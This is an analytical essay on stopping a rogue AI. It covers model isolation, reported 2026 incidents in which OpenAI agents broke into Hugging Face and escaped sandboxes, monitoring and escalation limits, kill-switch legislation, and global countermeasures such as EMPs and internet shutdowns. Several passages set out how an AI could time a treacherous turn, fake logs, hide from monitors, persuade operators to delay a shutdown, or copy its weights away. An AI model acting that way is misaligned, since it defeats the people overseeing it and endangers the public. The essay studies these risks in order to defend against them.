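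*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion to Alfonseca and colleagues through Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to other questions about what programs do. The paper's argument has the same limit, since it concerns a checker for arbitrary programs. The paper also notes that some questions about how a program is built are decidable, such as whether its description has at most 100 states. Developers could therefore require features that are easy to check, but those features might not be enough to make the system safe.

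### How developers isolate frontier models today

Babcock and colleagues focused mainly on laboratory tests, where researchers can physically disconnect a system from the internet. Companies now sell their most advanced models as agents with internet access and run many instances at once, so these models are neither isolated nor confined to one room that someone could flood.

OpenAI has moved towards isolation, but only during training. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company reduced their routes to the internet but kept some for measurement, record-keeping and checking identities, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. It also built an "offline world", a saved copy of web pages where models could practise browsing. A model still got out and reached an outside chatbot through an error in the settings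 for DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses.

OpenAI paused training on 20 September, after this escape, and assigned teams of AI agents to look for more weaknesses. They found flaws in almost every service that still had limited internet access, Business Standard reported. But in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI said the agents had found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from its monitors. Both reports can be true, because using a flaw may set off an alarm. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced on 23 October that its frontier models would no longer have internet access during training, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

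The Hugging Face break-in and the later escape show that software barriers can fail. Neither incident tested an air gap, because in both cases the machines were physically connected to the internet, with software meant to block the connection.

A real air gap would be expensive. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said that it would require research teams to work at data centres around the world, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*. He questioned whether the extra security would justify the cost. His doubt may be reasonable for today's models, but the benefit of isolation would be much larger for a system that people might not be able to stop once it got out.

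Even an air gap around training would protect the outside world only until the developer released the model. ETV Bharat notes that many of OpenAI's new models are meant to power agents that browse the web and run apps, so the company will eventually have to connect them to the internet for its customers.

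## Noticing the danger and getting a shutdown carried out in time

Once a company has connected a model to the internet and sold it to customers, its operators can no longer rely on isolation. People have to notice that the system has become dangerous, agree to stop it, and do so before the system gets out of reach. A circuit breaker opens in a fraction of a second, so nearly all of the delay is likely to come before anyone touches the breaker.

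### The treacherous turn

A system that expects people to stop it has a reason to behave well until they no longer can. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when such a system stops cooperating. Its goals can stay the same throughout, because cooperation serves them best while the system is weak and open resistance would get it switched off or retrained, but resistance serves them better once it is strong enough to win.

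The system also has to decide how long to wait. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its chance of success is 60% if it acts today and 95% if it acts in a year. If there is a 20% chance that its operators will replace or retrain it during that year, waiting gives it a 0.8 × 0.95, or 76%, chance of success. Acting today would be better only if the chance of replacement or retraining were above about 37%. AI companies replace their models often, so a hostile system might have reason to act before it was ready, and a failed attempt would warn people. But if it expected the next model to share its goals, it would lose little by waiting.

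The possibility of a treacherous turn makes good behaviour in tests much less reassuring. Suppose developers initially think there is a 10% chance that a system is hostile. If a hostile system would misbehave in half of all tests, five clean results bring that chance down to about 0.3%. If a hostile system would recognise every test and behave well, it would get the same five clean results as a safe system, and the chance would still be 10%.

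If a capable system might behave well only to deceive its operators, developers should see clumsy deception from weaker models before they see competent deception. To deceive its operators, a system has to realise that they are watching, form a plan and hide it, and a model that is bad at any of these will give itself away. This prediction offers a way to test the theory, which people could otherwise use to dismiss any amount of good behaviour. But developers would probably train the model until the clumsy attempts stopped, and it would then be hard to tell whether they had removed the intention to deceive or only the clumsiness.

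### How long noticing took in July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face is a real example of delay in noticing the danger. AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One* reports that OpenAI's agents carried out the attack between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that OpenAI detected unusual activity on 19 July and announced its involvement on 21 July. OpenAI says it traced the attack to its agents on 20 July.

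That was nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended. Even a perfect off-switch would have made no difference, because nobody at OpenAI knew they needed to use it. A nine-day delay would matter even more with a system that was copying itself. If the number of copies doubled every day, one would become 512 in that time.

OpenAI has since introduced an AI monitor that, according to Axios, reads the agents' chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts) and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This rule is sensible because a person who is unsure or distracted should end up pausing the system. OpenAI says the new monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but the company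 made this claim already knowing what the attack looked like.

False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. Suppose a monitor checks a million agent sessions a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand. Staff would get 1,000 false alarms a day. If each took half an hour, handling them would take more than 60 people working eight-hour shifts. A company that found this too expensive could make the monitor less sensitive, but the monitor would then miss more real attacks.

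Anthropic tested how often its own monitoring catches sabotage, using 40 specially designed simulated attacks. Over ten trials, it never caught 20 of them and caught only 8 every time, Axios reported, so it must have caught the other 12 in some trials but not others. Running the monitor repeatedly might catch more of those 12, but would probably do little about the 20 it always missed. METR also spent three weeks attacking the system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

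### Whether the system could talk people out of acting

Even when an alarm works, the system might persuade the person who receives it to do nothing. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This is much better evidence than Yudkowsky's role-plays, because the researchers compared AI with skilled people and published their results.

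The result still doesn't show that an AI could talk an operator out of a shutdown. An operator who has just received an alarm has reason to distrust the AI, while someone deciding whether to give to charity has no particular reason to distrust the person asking. The result is also a comparison, and three times a low success rate can still be low. If a canvasser would persuade 2% of people and an AI 6%, the AI would still fail 94% of the time.

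But the system may get more than one attempt. If each argument had a 6% chance of success and the system could try ten, its chance of succeeding at least once would be about 46%. It might also need only to delay the shutdown, without persuading anyone that it is safe. An operator who would never agree to release a dangerous AI might well agree to wait an hour for more information, especially if a shutdown would be expensive and embarrassing. An hour could be long enough for the system to send its weights elsewhere.

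A system's chance of preventing a shutdown depends heavily on how many people have to agree to it. Suppose that five operators are on duty and the system has a 30% chance of persuading any one of them not to act. If each can order a shutdown alone, the system has to persuade all five, and its chance is 0.3^5, or about 0.2%. If all five have to agree, persuading one is enough, and its chance is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. A laboratory should therefore not require several people to approve a shutdown, even though it is sensible to require this for a system's release.

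These figures assume that the operators judge independently. But they might all be reading the same false report, and then five operators would protect people little better than one. Operators can refuse to talk to a suspect system, but that doesn't help if their information comes from software the system can alter.

### Six rungs of escalation

If the people nearest the system can't or won't stop it, others have to. Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder with six rungs, ending with a power cut because that costs most and is the least precise:

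| Rung | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detecting and monitoring the activity | Developer or the company using the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| 2. Voluntarily disconnecting it or revoking its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts or passwords that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies are running on computers the developer doesn't control |
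| 4. Shutting down the building | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, can't be reached, or is compromised |
| 5. Forcing others to disconnect it from the network | Internet carriers, internet exchanges and the data centre operator | Authorities have to reach many private companies, and may miss a connection |
| 6. Cutting grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the building running, or the system uses computers abroad |

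The two lowest rungs already show signs of weakness. Colgan and colleagues note that agents in tests may have been able to get round monitoring, and that agents have acquired and used credentials their operators didn't know about.

They illustrate the rest of the ladder with an imaginary case. A medium-sized firm licenses a leading model, trains it further for cyber operations, and runs it on rented machines in a shared data centre. The original developer can't shut the model down because the licence gives it no control over the agent or the hardware. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates more accounts for itself under the firm's billing arrangements and starts collecting payments disguised as consulting fees. The firm notices nothing because the agent gives it false logs.

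The agent in this story is running in one building, so nobody needs to search for hidden copies. The obstacle is getting somebody to stop it. Colgan and colleagues conclude that even in a case like this, American officials couldn't lawfully cut the grid supply quickly, and that backup generators would take over if they did. A court could order an unwilling data centre operator to shut down, but that takes time. The laws that officials might use to force network companies to act are ill-suited to the job, untested, or both.

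Colgan and colleagues considered only American law and fairly moderate emergencies, and they accept that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in an emergency that threatened civilisation. The law would therefore be a weaker obstacle to stopping an AI that was openly attacking everyone. But a hostile superintelligence would have good reason to make its activities look like a moderate problem for as long as possible, and officials who weren't sure how serious the problem was would probably stay within the law.

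Even quick legal action might not be enough. Colgan and colleagues say pulling the plug is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order. They say some agents already seem able to move rapidly to almost any device. This is plausible for the small program that directs an agent, which can get its answers from a model running elsewhere, but much less plausible for a frontier model, which needs a server with several GPUs. If the program moves but still depends on the same model, the model's developer can stop both.

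#### Several failures at once

The last step matters only if the earlier ones have failed, and Colgan and colleagues describe four ways they could fail. The developer may be unwilling or unable to act. The system may have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against the developer. Or people may take too long to agree that they have lost control.

A capable system could cause these four failures deliberately, Colgan and colleagues point out, by deceiving or coercing the people who would order a shutdown, or by attacking the computers that would carry it out. One success can also lead to several others. If the system falsifies its monitoring, the developer sees no reason to act, officials have no evidence to show a judge, and nobody asks the data centre to do anything. Treating the failures as independent would therefore understate the risk. If each had an independent 10% chance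 of happening, all four would happen together only once in 10,000 times.

An off-switch protects people better if it doesn't depend on the same information or equipment as the other safeguards. A data centre manager who can see unexplained power use on a separate meter and has the authority to open the breakers is a useful safeguard even if every log has been falsified.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

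Governments would also have to work out what they were dealing with. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency. Participants played senior American national security officials who had to recommend a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

The participants wanted "very different and mutually incompatible responses" depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. For example, a government that blames China may threaten to retaliate, while one that blames a rogue AI may need China's help to shut down servers there. If the government retaliates before learning that an AI was responsible, it probably won't get that help. A rogue AI could exploit this by leaving false evidence that points to a foreign government.

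Many participants in the exercise thought the United States currently lacked the means to deal with an attack like the simulated one. They said that if a rogue AI was responsible, an effective response might be nearly impossible because the AI had already spread so widely. They wanted faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed plan prepared before any crisis. An exercise like this can't show whether a real response would fail. Because the simulated attack was already worldwide when the officials met, it also gives little evidence of how they would do against a system caught earlier.

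People can also blame AI when it has done nothing. In November 2026, technical failures disrupted Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration, among others. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that a technology contact believed superintelligence could be responsible, though Mullin was 98% certain the failures weren't cyberattacks. IBTimes UK reported that investigators found ordinary causes, including a router installation and a software bug. A government that shut down AI systems after every such rumour would soon lose public support for shutdowns.

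These decisions would be easier if officials had agreed beforehand on what counts as an emergency, but RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. AI companies' published safety frameworks also differ on when to escalate a problem.

### How dependence raises the price of a shutdown

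A company that shuts down its best model loses money immediately, and there may turn out to have been no danger. Suppose a shutdown would cost a company $200 million a day, and leaving the system running for another day carries a 1% chance of doing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so shutting down would be better overall. But if the company would go bankrupt after paying $10 billion, its own expected loss is only $100 million, half the cost of the shutdown, so it has a financial reason to keep the system running.

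A shutdown would also hurt customers. A hospital that uses AI to check prescriptions can return the work to pharmacists only if it still employs enough of them. Otherwise, a sudden shutdown could harm patients. Careem recovered quickly from the strikes on Amazon's data centres because it could move its services elsewhere. AI customers could similarly keep a second supplier or trained staff, but many will probably decide that a backup they may never need costs too much.

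A system preparing a treacherous turn would become harder to shut down without doing anything suspicious. The longer it behaved well, the more people would rely on it, and the stronger the evidence they would demand before switching it off.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be impossible. For the second kind, it recommends investing immediately in resilience to limit what an AI can attack. Whether control can be regained may depend partly on how much disruption people will accept. If a country could stop a system only by shutting down the software that runs its hospitals and banks, its government might delay until the system could no longer be stopped.

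### Bills and orders for an off-switch

Lawmakers responded to the July attack with several proposals. The most detailed is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to use that ability in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

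Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. A system that its operator offers to others is covered only if it also earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident. The department would have to consult the Commerce Department and intelligence officials before ordering a shutdown, and could fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

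These provisions leave several gaps. The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and covers only systems that a company offers to others, so it might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack, which began in an internal test of an unreleased model. Read literally, the revenue rule would also exclude a model in its first year on sale, because it would have earned nothing the year before. The July attack was over within three days, so a report that arrives 15 days after an incident could come too late to stop anything.

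The fine may be too small as well. A company with revenue of $70 billion a year takes in about $190 million a day. If most of that came from one model, the company could pay $20 million a day to keep the model running and still make more than it would by shutting it down. Defying a federal order would have other costs, such as lawsuits and lost customers, but a penalty meant for an emergency should probably not depend on those to be effective.

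Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a switch on any advanced model sold in the United States. The companies would decide when to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any one senator can stop, and fellow Republican Rand Paul objected. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He wanted a bipartisan committee to study the risks first, and Kennedy replied that another study could cause more delay.

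Paul has a point about breadth, since most software with some AI in it is harmless. But lawmakers could deal with this by covering only the largest models, as the House bill tries to do. Kennedy's bill is also weak because it leaves the decision to companies that have a financial reason not to act. It would help when a company wanted to stop its system but lacked the means, but not when the company refused.

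A third bill, the Frontier Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This power would be most useful before a system was finished.

In late November the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the new members take their seats on 3 January 2027, when bills that have not become law lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, thought it was still unclear what form AI legislation would take. The Democratic majorities are too small to override a presidential veto without Republican votes, and President Trump has called the idea that AI will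 take over the world a "hoax".

#### California and Britain

California has gone further towards giving officials a switch of their own. On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order telling state agencies to report by 16 November on whether a mandatory switch was feasible. The order didn't impose one, as The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026) pointed out. Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed a bill with a similar requirement, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

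The agencies' report recommended letting the state order an immediate halt if it had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the order would take effect at once, and the developer could then challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that developers would have to show that they could shut their models down. They would also have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of the current 15 days.

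These proposals partly answer Colgan and colleagues, who complained in October that policy proposals concentrated on who should decide to stop a system and neglected how to stop it. Holding the court case after the shutdown removes one cause of delay, and a demonstration would show whether the switch works on an ordinary day. Neither measure would help much with the imaginary firm whose agent ran on rented machines, because the original developer had no control over it. A California order might also have little effect on a copy in another country.

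The recommendations are not binding, and California can't yet order such a shutdown. Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted a bill and that he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). The legislature was due to return on 7 December.

The British government had no comparable bill on its list when it published its *Artificial intelligence update* on 7 September 2026. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

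### Whether someone could hijack the switch

Critics of these laws argue that a mandatory switch could itself become a weapon. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes this argument. If hospitals, banks and power companies all depend on a few AI models, anyone who gained control of the switch could disrupt all of them at once. A hostile government might try this during a war. A rogue AI might use the switch to shut down the AI systems defending people against it.

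The article opens with an imaginary rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out its human controllers. This is a good reason not to rely on a switch that works through those servers, but a switch could still be useful because somebody in the building could open the breakers.

Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act reply that the danger is no longer hypothetical. Congressman Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) argues that models get better at escaping their controls as they become more capable, and cites the recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. This argument supports having some way to stop a system, but doesn't show that the switch would be secure.

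The better reply is that companies can already turn off their own servers, so an attacker who took over the right accounts could turn them off today. Under Lieu's bill, Homeland Security would send an order to the company and its staff would carry it out, so the government wouldn't need a remote control that somebody could steal. An attacker might still forge an order, but a phone call to a known official would expose most forgeries. The critics' argument is much stronger against a switch that outsiders could operate directly over the internet, or one built into the chips.

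Making the switch harder to hijack tends to make it slower. Staff who have to check an order and walk to a breaker are hard to hack, but they may take half an hour to do what a computer could do in a second. OpenAI told Axios that it wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would be fast but would also let an attacker stop the system by faking an alarm. A company could limit the damage from a faked alarm by letting the software pause a model for an hour and requiring a person to approve anything longer. But if that person did nothing, the model would start again, so the company would have to decide whether it feared a false alarm or a deceived operator more.

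## Measures that would reach a system spread around the world

Off-switch laws work through companies, so they can't stop copies on computers that nobody has identified. Stopping those copies would take a measure that reached everywhere at once. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, RAND scientist Vermeer (2025) examined three such measures: setting off nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics, shutting down the internet, and releasing other programs to fight the AI.

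He looked only at measures the United States might carry out alone and at short notice. He also assumed an AI that threatened people on a huge scale and could survive without anyone to maintain it. These conditions together are close to the worst case, so his results don't show what several countries could do together with time to prepare.

Each of these measures would hurt people as well as the AI. Vermeer argues that a nuclear pulse would make sense only if it hindered the AI in achieving its aims more than it hindered people in surviving and fighting back. The same test applies to the other measures.

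### How an electromagnetic pulse damages electronics

A nuclear explosion more than about 30 kilometres up can produce a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a burst of radio energy that can damage electronics over a wide area. Savage, Gilbert and Radasky (2010), in *The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) and Its Impact*, explain how the strongest part forms. The bomb typically releases about 0.1% of its energy as gamma rays. Those heading downwards knock electrons loose from air molecules. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths in the same way, so together they form an enormous electric current that sends out radio waves, as the current in a transmitter mast does. No nuclear radiation reaches the ground, and the field there often peaks within a few nanoseconds and is over in about a microsecond.

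The pulse induces voltages in anything made of metal. Its peak is usually put at 50,000 volts per metre, so a wire one centimetre long could pick up 500 volts, while a modern processor runs on about one volt. The surge might only force a device to restart, or it might burn out a component. Longer cables collect more energy, so a server's power cable endangers it more than the tiny wires on its chips do. Data centres rely on optical fibre for long-distance connections, and fibre with no metal in it picks up nothing.

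A much slower part of the pulse follows and drives currents through long power lines, which can overheat transformers or make the grid's voltage collapse. Vermeer's plan relies on the fast part to wreck electronics. He treats damage to the grid mainly as an unwanted side effect, though he notes that a blackout might also hinder the AI.

Buildings give a lot of protection. According to Vermeer, windowless metal walls cut the field by a factor of ten, which would reduce the 500 volts in that one-centimetre wire to 50. Brick and concrete help less. *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Protection and Resilience Guidelines for Critical Infrastructure and Equipment* (2019), from CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, recommends shielding that blocks about 97% of the field, which would leave roughly 16 volts. Many sites could have this for far less than 1% of the cost of their systems. Military-grade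 shielding blocks at least 99.99% and adds 1% to 5% to the cost of a new system. Shielding a few servers might be fairly cheap for an AI that expected an attack.

Nobody has tried an electromagnetic pulse on modern infrastructure. The only direct experience comes from 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union each set off several nuclear weapons at high altitude. One American test, Starfish Prime, knocked out streetlights and telephone service in Hawaii, according to Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI*. Savage and colleagues report that the Soviet tests, which took place over land, damaged long cables, radar systems and diesel generators. Data centres depend on such generators when the grid fails.

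Savage and colleagues expect an electromagnetic pulse to cause more trouble now than in 1962, when electronics used hardy vacuum tubes and bulky relays. But they reject the idea that every device would fail, and they doubt that more than a very small fraction of vehicles would suddenly stop. Vermeer sees no practical way to find out how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

### How many explosions it would take

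A bigger bomb doesn't solve the problem, because above a certain size the electric field levels off at around 50,000 volts per metre. The explosion also makes the air conduct electricity, which limits the field. Detonating the bomb higher up exposes more ground but weakens the field.

Savage and colleagues diagram the pulse from an explosion 75 kilometres up. It reaches the ground as far as the horizon, nearly 1,000 kilometres away, and covers about 3 million square kilometres, but the average field across that area is only 10.4% of the maximum. From the same kind of diagram, Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce more than 75% of the peak field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland.

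The contiguous United States covers about 8 million square kilometres, so the number of explosions needed is:

8,000,000 / 100,000 = 80

Vermeer gives a range of 50 to 100. For a tenth of the world's 150 million square kilometres of land, the number is:

0.1 × 150,000,000 / 100,000 = 150

Covering all of the world's land would take 1,500 explosions. These figures are rough, and round patches have to overlap to leave no gaps, which pushes the numbers up. The numbers also depend heavily on how strong the field has to be. A handful of explosions might cover the United States if a tenth of the peak field were enough, but 80 wouldn't be enough if the AI's servers were well shielded.

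The United States has a few thousand nuclear warheads, so using 150 is possible, although it would also need suitable missiles to carry them. The explosions would also have to be spaced out, because each one ionises the air, and the air has to recover before the next one can work properly. Vermeer doesn't know how long this takes. During any delay, copies of the AI in places not yet hit would have warning and could send their weights elsewhere or shut down and disconnect.

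Other nuclear powers would see the missiles launch but could not tell that they were aimed at an AI. Vermeer thinks the attack would look exactly like a first strike, and that even friendly countries might retaliate. The United States could explain its plan in advance, but each additional government it told would make the AI more likely to find out.

A pulse is also rarely the best option. If people know which data centres the AI is using, they can cut the power there and do far less damage, as Vermeer points out. If they don't know, the pulse has to cover whole countries, including their cities. That leaves only desperate cases in which the AI could be almost anywhere and nothing less destructive would reach it.

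### What the pulse would do to people

Experts disagree sharply about how badly a pulse would damage the power supply. In a passage that CISA quotes, a commission created by Congress claimed in 2017 that a country with only a few nuclear weapons could use such a pulse to threaten the survival of most Americans.

A three-year study by the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body, reached a much milder conclusion in 2019. It found that the slow part of the pulse could black out several states or more, but none of its scenarios produced a nationwide collapse. Power Magazine reported that the study did not support warnings of a national blackout lasting months or years.

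The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force, a group convened by the US Air Force, thought this was too optimistic. EDTF (2019) argued that EPRI's tests understated how many of the grid's protective relays, which disconnect faulty equipment, would fail. The grid has more than a million of them. It also objected that EPRI had not chosen the locations where explosions would produce the strongest fields, and that several explosions would do more harm than one. Horton acknowledged in EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them* that EPRI had studied only the transmission system and that a pulse "would hit everything".

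Even if EPRI is right about the attacks it modelled, it didn't model a government setting off 80 nuclear weapons above its own territory. Vermeer's plan depends on the pulse being destructive. If EPRI's milder results also held for other electronics, the pulse would harm people less, but it would probably also spare much of the AI's hardware.

Ordinary blackouts give some idea of how many people would die if the power were cut. The researchers Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated that the blackout of August 2003, which lasted about a day in New York City, caused around 90 extra deaths there. The city had about 8 million people, so at the same rate, a day without power across the whole United States, with about 340 million, would cause roughly 3,800 deaths.

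A blackout lasting weeks would be much worse than that daily rate suggests, because water pumps stop, hospital generators run out of fuel, and food spoils. After a pulse, engineers might have to replace damaged transformers, and manufacturers can take more than a year to deliver a large one. Repair crews would also have to work with damaged phones and computers.

### Shutting down the internet

The aim of an internet shutdown would be to keep the AI from reaching new computers and its copies from working together. The internet has no central switch, because engineers built it to keep working when parts of it fail. Vermeer considers attacking the system that finds routes for data, the system that looks up domain names, and the physical connections.

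#### Routes between networks

The internet consists of many thousands of separately run networks. Using a set of rules called the border gateway protocol, each network announces which blocks of addresses it can reach to its neighbours, which pass the information on. If a network withdraws its announcements, other networks can no longer find a route to it. Vox notes that a mistake involving this protocol caused Facebook's large outage in 2021. The outage lasted about six hours, partly because Facebook's engineers had lost the tools they would normally use to fix it.

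The largest networks, called Tier 1 providers, own the main long-distance connections and exchange traffic with one another for free. Vermeer thinks nearly the entire internet would become unreachable if they all withdrew their routes at once. But the American government would have to control nearly all of these companies at the same time. There is no published list of them, and most are probably based abroad. Automatic monitoring might undo the changes, and a capable AI might get around them by using smaller networks that still had direct links.

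Attackers could also revoke the digital certificates that a newer security scheme uses to check route announcements. Most networks don't use that scheme, so this wouldn't affect them.

#### The domain name system

The domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of addresses, has 13 root servers at the top, which point computers towards the right part of the directory. Twelve organisations run them, using nearly 2,000 machines around the world. Nine of the twelve have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries. Vermeer therefore thinks that shutting down DNS might be easier than shutting down routing.

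It would also take longer to work, because many computers keep copies of recent answers. Vermeer expects most lookups to start failing only after a day. Even then, the AI might not need them, because it could store the numerical addresses and use them directly. At four bytes each, a million ordinary addresses take up four megabytes, a tiny fraction of the space a large model's weights need. People would lose most websites and email, so of all the measures Vermeer examines, this one seems most likely to hurt people more than the AI.

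#### Exchange points and cables

Cutting the physical connections would be harder to get around. Networks exchange traffic at internet exchange points, which are often in a few large buildings in a city. Vermeer cites counts of more than 1,000 active exchange points and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Undersea cables carry over 99% of internet traffic between continents.

Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables would disrupt most internet traffic. But large companies have private connections that bypass the exchanges, and satellites and overland cables would remain. Disconnecting every exchange would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and Vermeer doubts that even this would do more than slow the internet down.

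A slow internet would be a serious obstacle to copying a large model. At 100 kilobits a second, the 8.4 trillion bits of Mistral Large 4's weights would take more than two and a half years to send. A 1,000-word message, at about 48,000 bits, would take about half a second. A partial shutdown of the internet could therefore nearly stop large models from spreading over the network, but existing copies could still coordinate. A person could also carry the weights to another site on a drive.

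#### Why a shutdown would not finish the job

Even a complete shutdown of the internet would only contain the AI. An instance running on a server with eight GPUs does its calculations inside that server, so it could keep making plans and controlling any locally connected equipment. People would still have to find and remove every copy, and organise the search without the internet.

A smaller failure gives some idea of how hard that might be. On 8 July 2022 the Canadian company Rogers lost its network for about a day, which cut off more than 12 million customers. Some people couldn't reach emergency services, and a payment system used by shops across the country stopped working. Rogers' engineers relied on the same network to talk to one another and reach their equipment, which slowed the repair.

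That was one company in one country, whereas a worldwide shutdown would disrupt many factories, banks and hospitals. The harm would depend on how long the shutdown lasted and which services had prepared for it. Vermeer expects massive economic damage. But a shutdown would be easier to reverse than a nuclear pulse, because most equipment would still work when people reconnected it.

### Regional blackouts and strikes

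Barnett and colleagues list shutting down parts of the power grid as a last resort that deserves research, along with electromagnetic pulses and cyber weapons that could reach a vast number of computers. They don't know whether any of these could stop a system that had spread widely outside data centres.

A blackout would work best against an AI on home and office computers, which usually have no backup power. It would be much less effective against one in data centres, because the authorities would have to wait for the generators to run out of fuel or stop tankers from delivering more. By the time the generators stopped, many hospitals and water companies in the region might also be running out of fuel.

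When the power returned, some computers might automatically restart the AI from its stored files. To prevent this, people would have to disconnect or clean the infected machines before the power came back, which would be very hard in the dark and without most of the phones and computers they would need.

A blackout also has advantages over a pulse. The authorities can limit it to one area, other nuclear powers have little reason to mistake it for an attack on them, and it doesn't have to damage equipment. When a fault blacked out Spain and Portugal in April 2025, engineers had restored nearly all power by the next morning.

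Missiles and bombs could destroy data centres or power stations, as the strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf showed. Vermeer set such strikes aside, along with high-powered microwave weapons, because they would be difficult to carry out on a global scale. He calls this an "initial, cursory examination", so he did not show that strikes would fail.

His judgement is still plausible. The world has roughly 10,000 data centres. Even an air force that could destroy 100 a day would need more than three months to destroy them all, and the AI could use that time to move. Many of the sites are in countries that would treat an attack as an act of war. The bombers would also miss single servers in offices and universities, and they would destroy much of the computing power that people needed for their own response.

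### Programs that fight the AI

The other approach is to leave the infrastructure running and attack the AI with software. Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the AI needed. A hunter/killer AI would look for copies of the rogue system and delete them.

A hunter AI and digital vermin would both have to break into computers that the rogue AI had already taken over and might be defending. The hunter would have one advantage: its operators could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have to steal its computing power. But a hunter able to beat a superintelligence might be too capable for people to control, and a tightly restricted one might lose. Digital vermin would need less intelligence, but they would also take computing power away from hospitals and everyone else using the same machines.

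Vermeer thinks these programs are more likely to work than a pulse or an internet shutdown, although he calls them highly speculative. Nate Soares of MIRI broadly agreed with Vermeer's conclusions but told Vox that he was even more sceptical about using one AI to control another. His doubt seems strongest for a superintelligence. A hunter program with far more computing power would have a better chance against a weaker rogue AI that was short of chips.

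The measures can also interfere with one another. Vermeer suggests combining them, for example by releasing a hunter and then restricting the internet to stop the AI from spreading further. But the hunter needs the internet to reach the AI's copies, so shutting it down too early would protect any copies the hunter hadn't yet found.

### Whether the AI would suffer more than people

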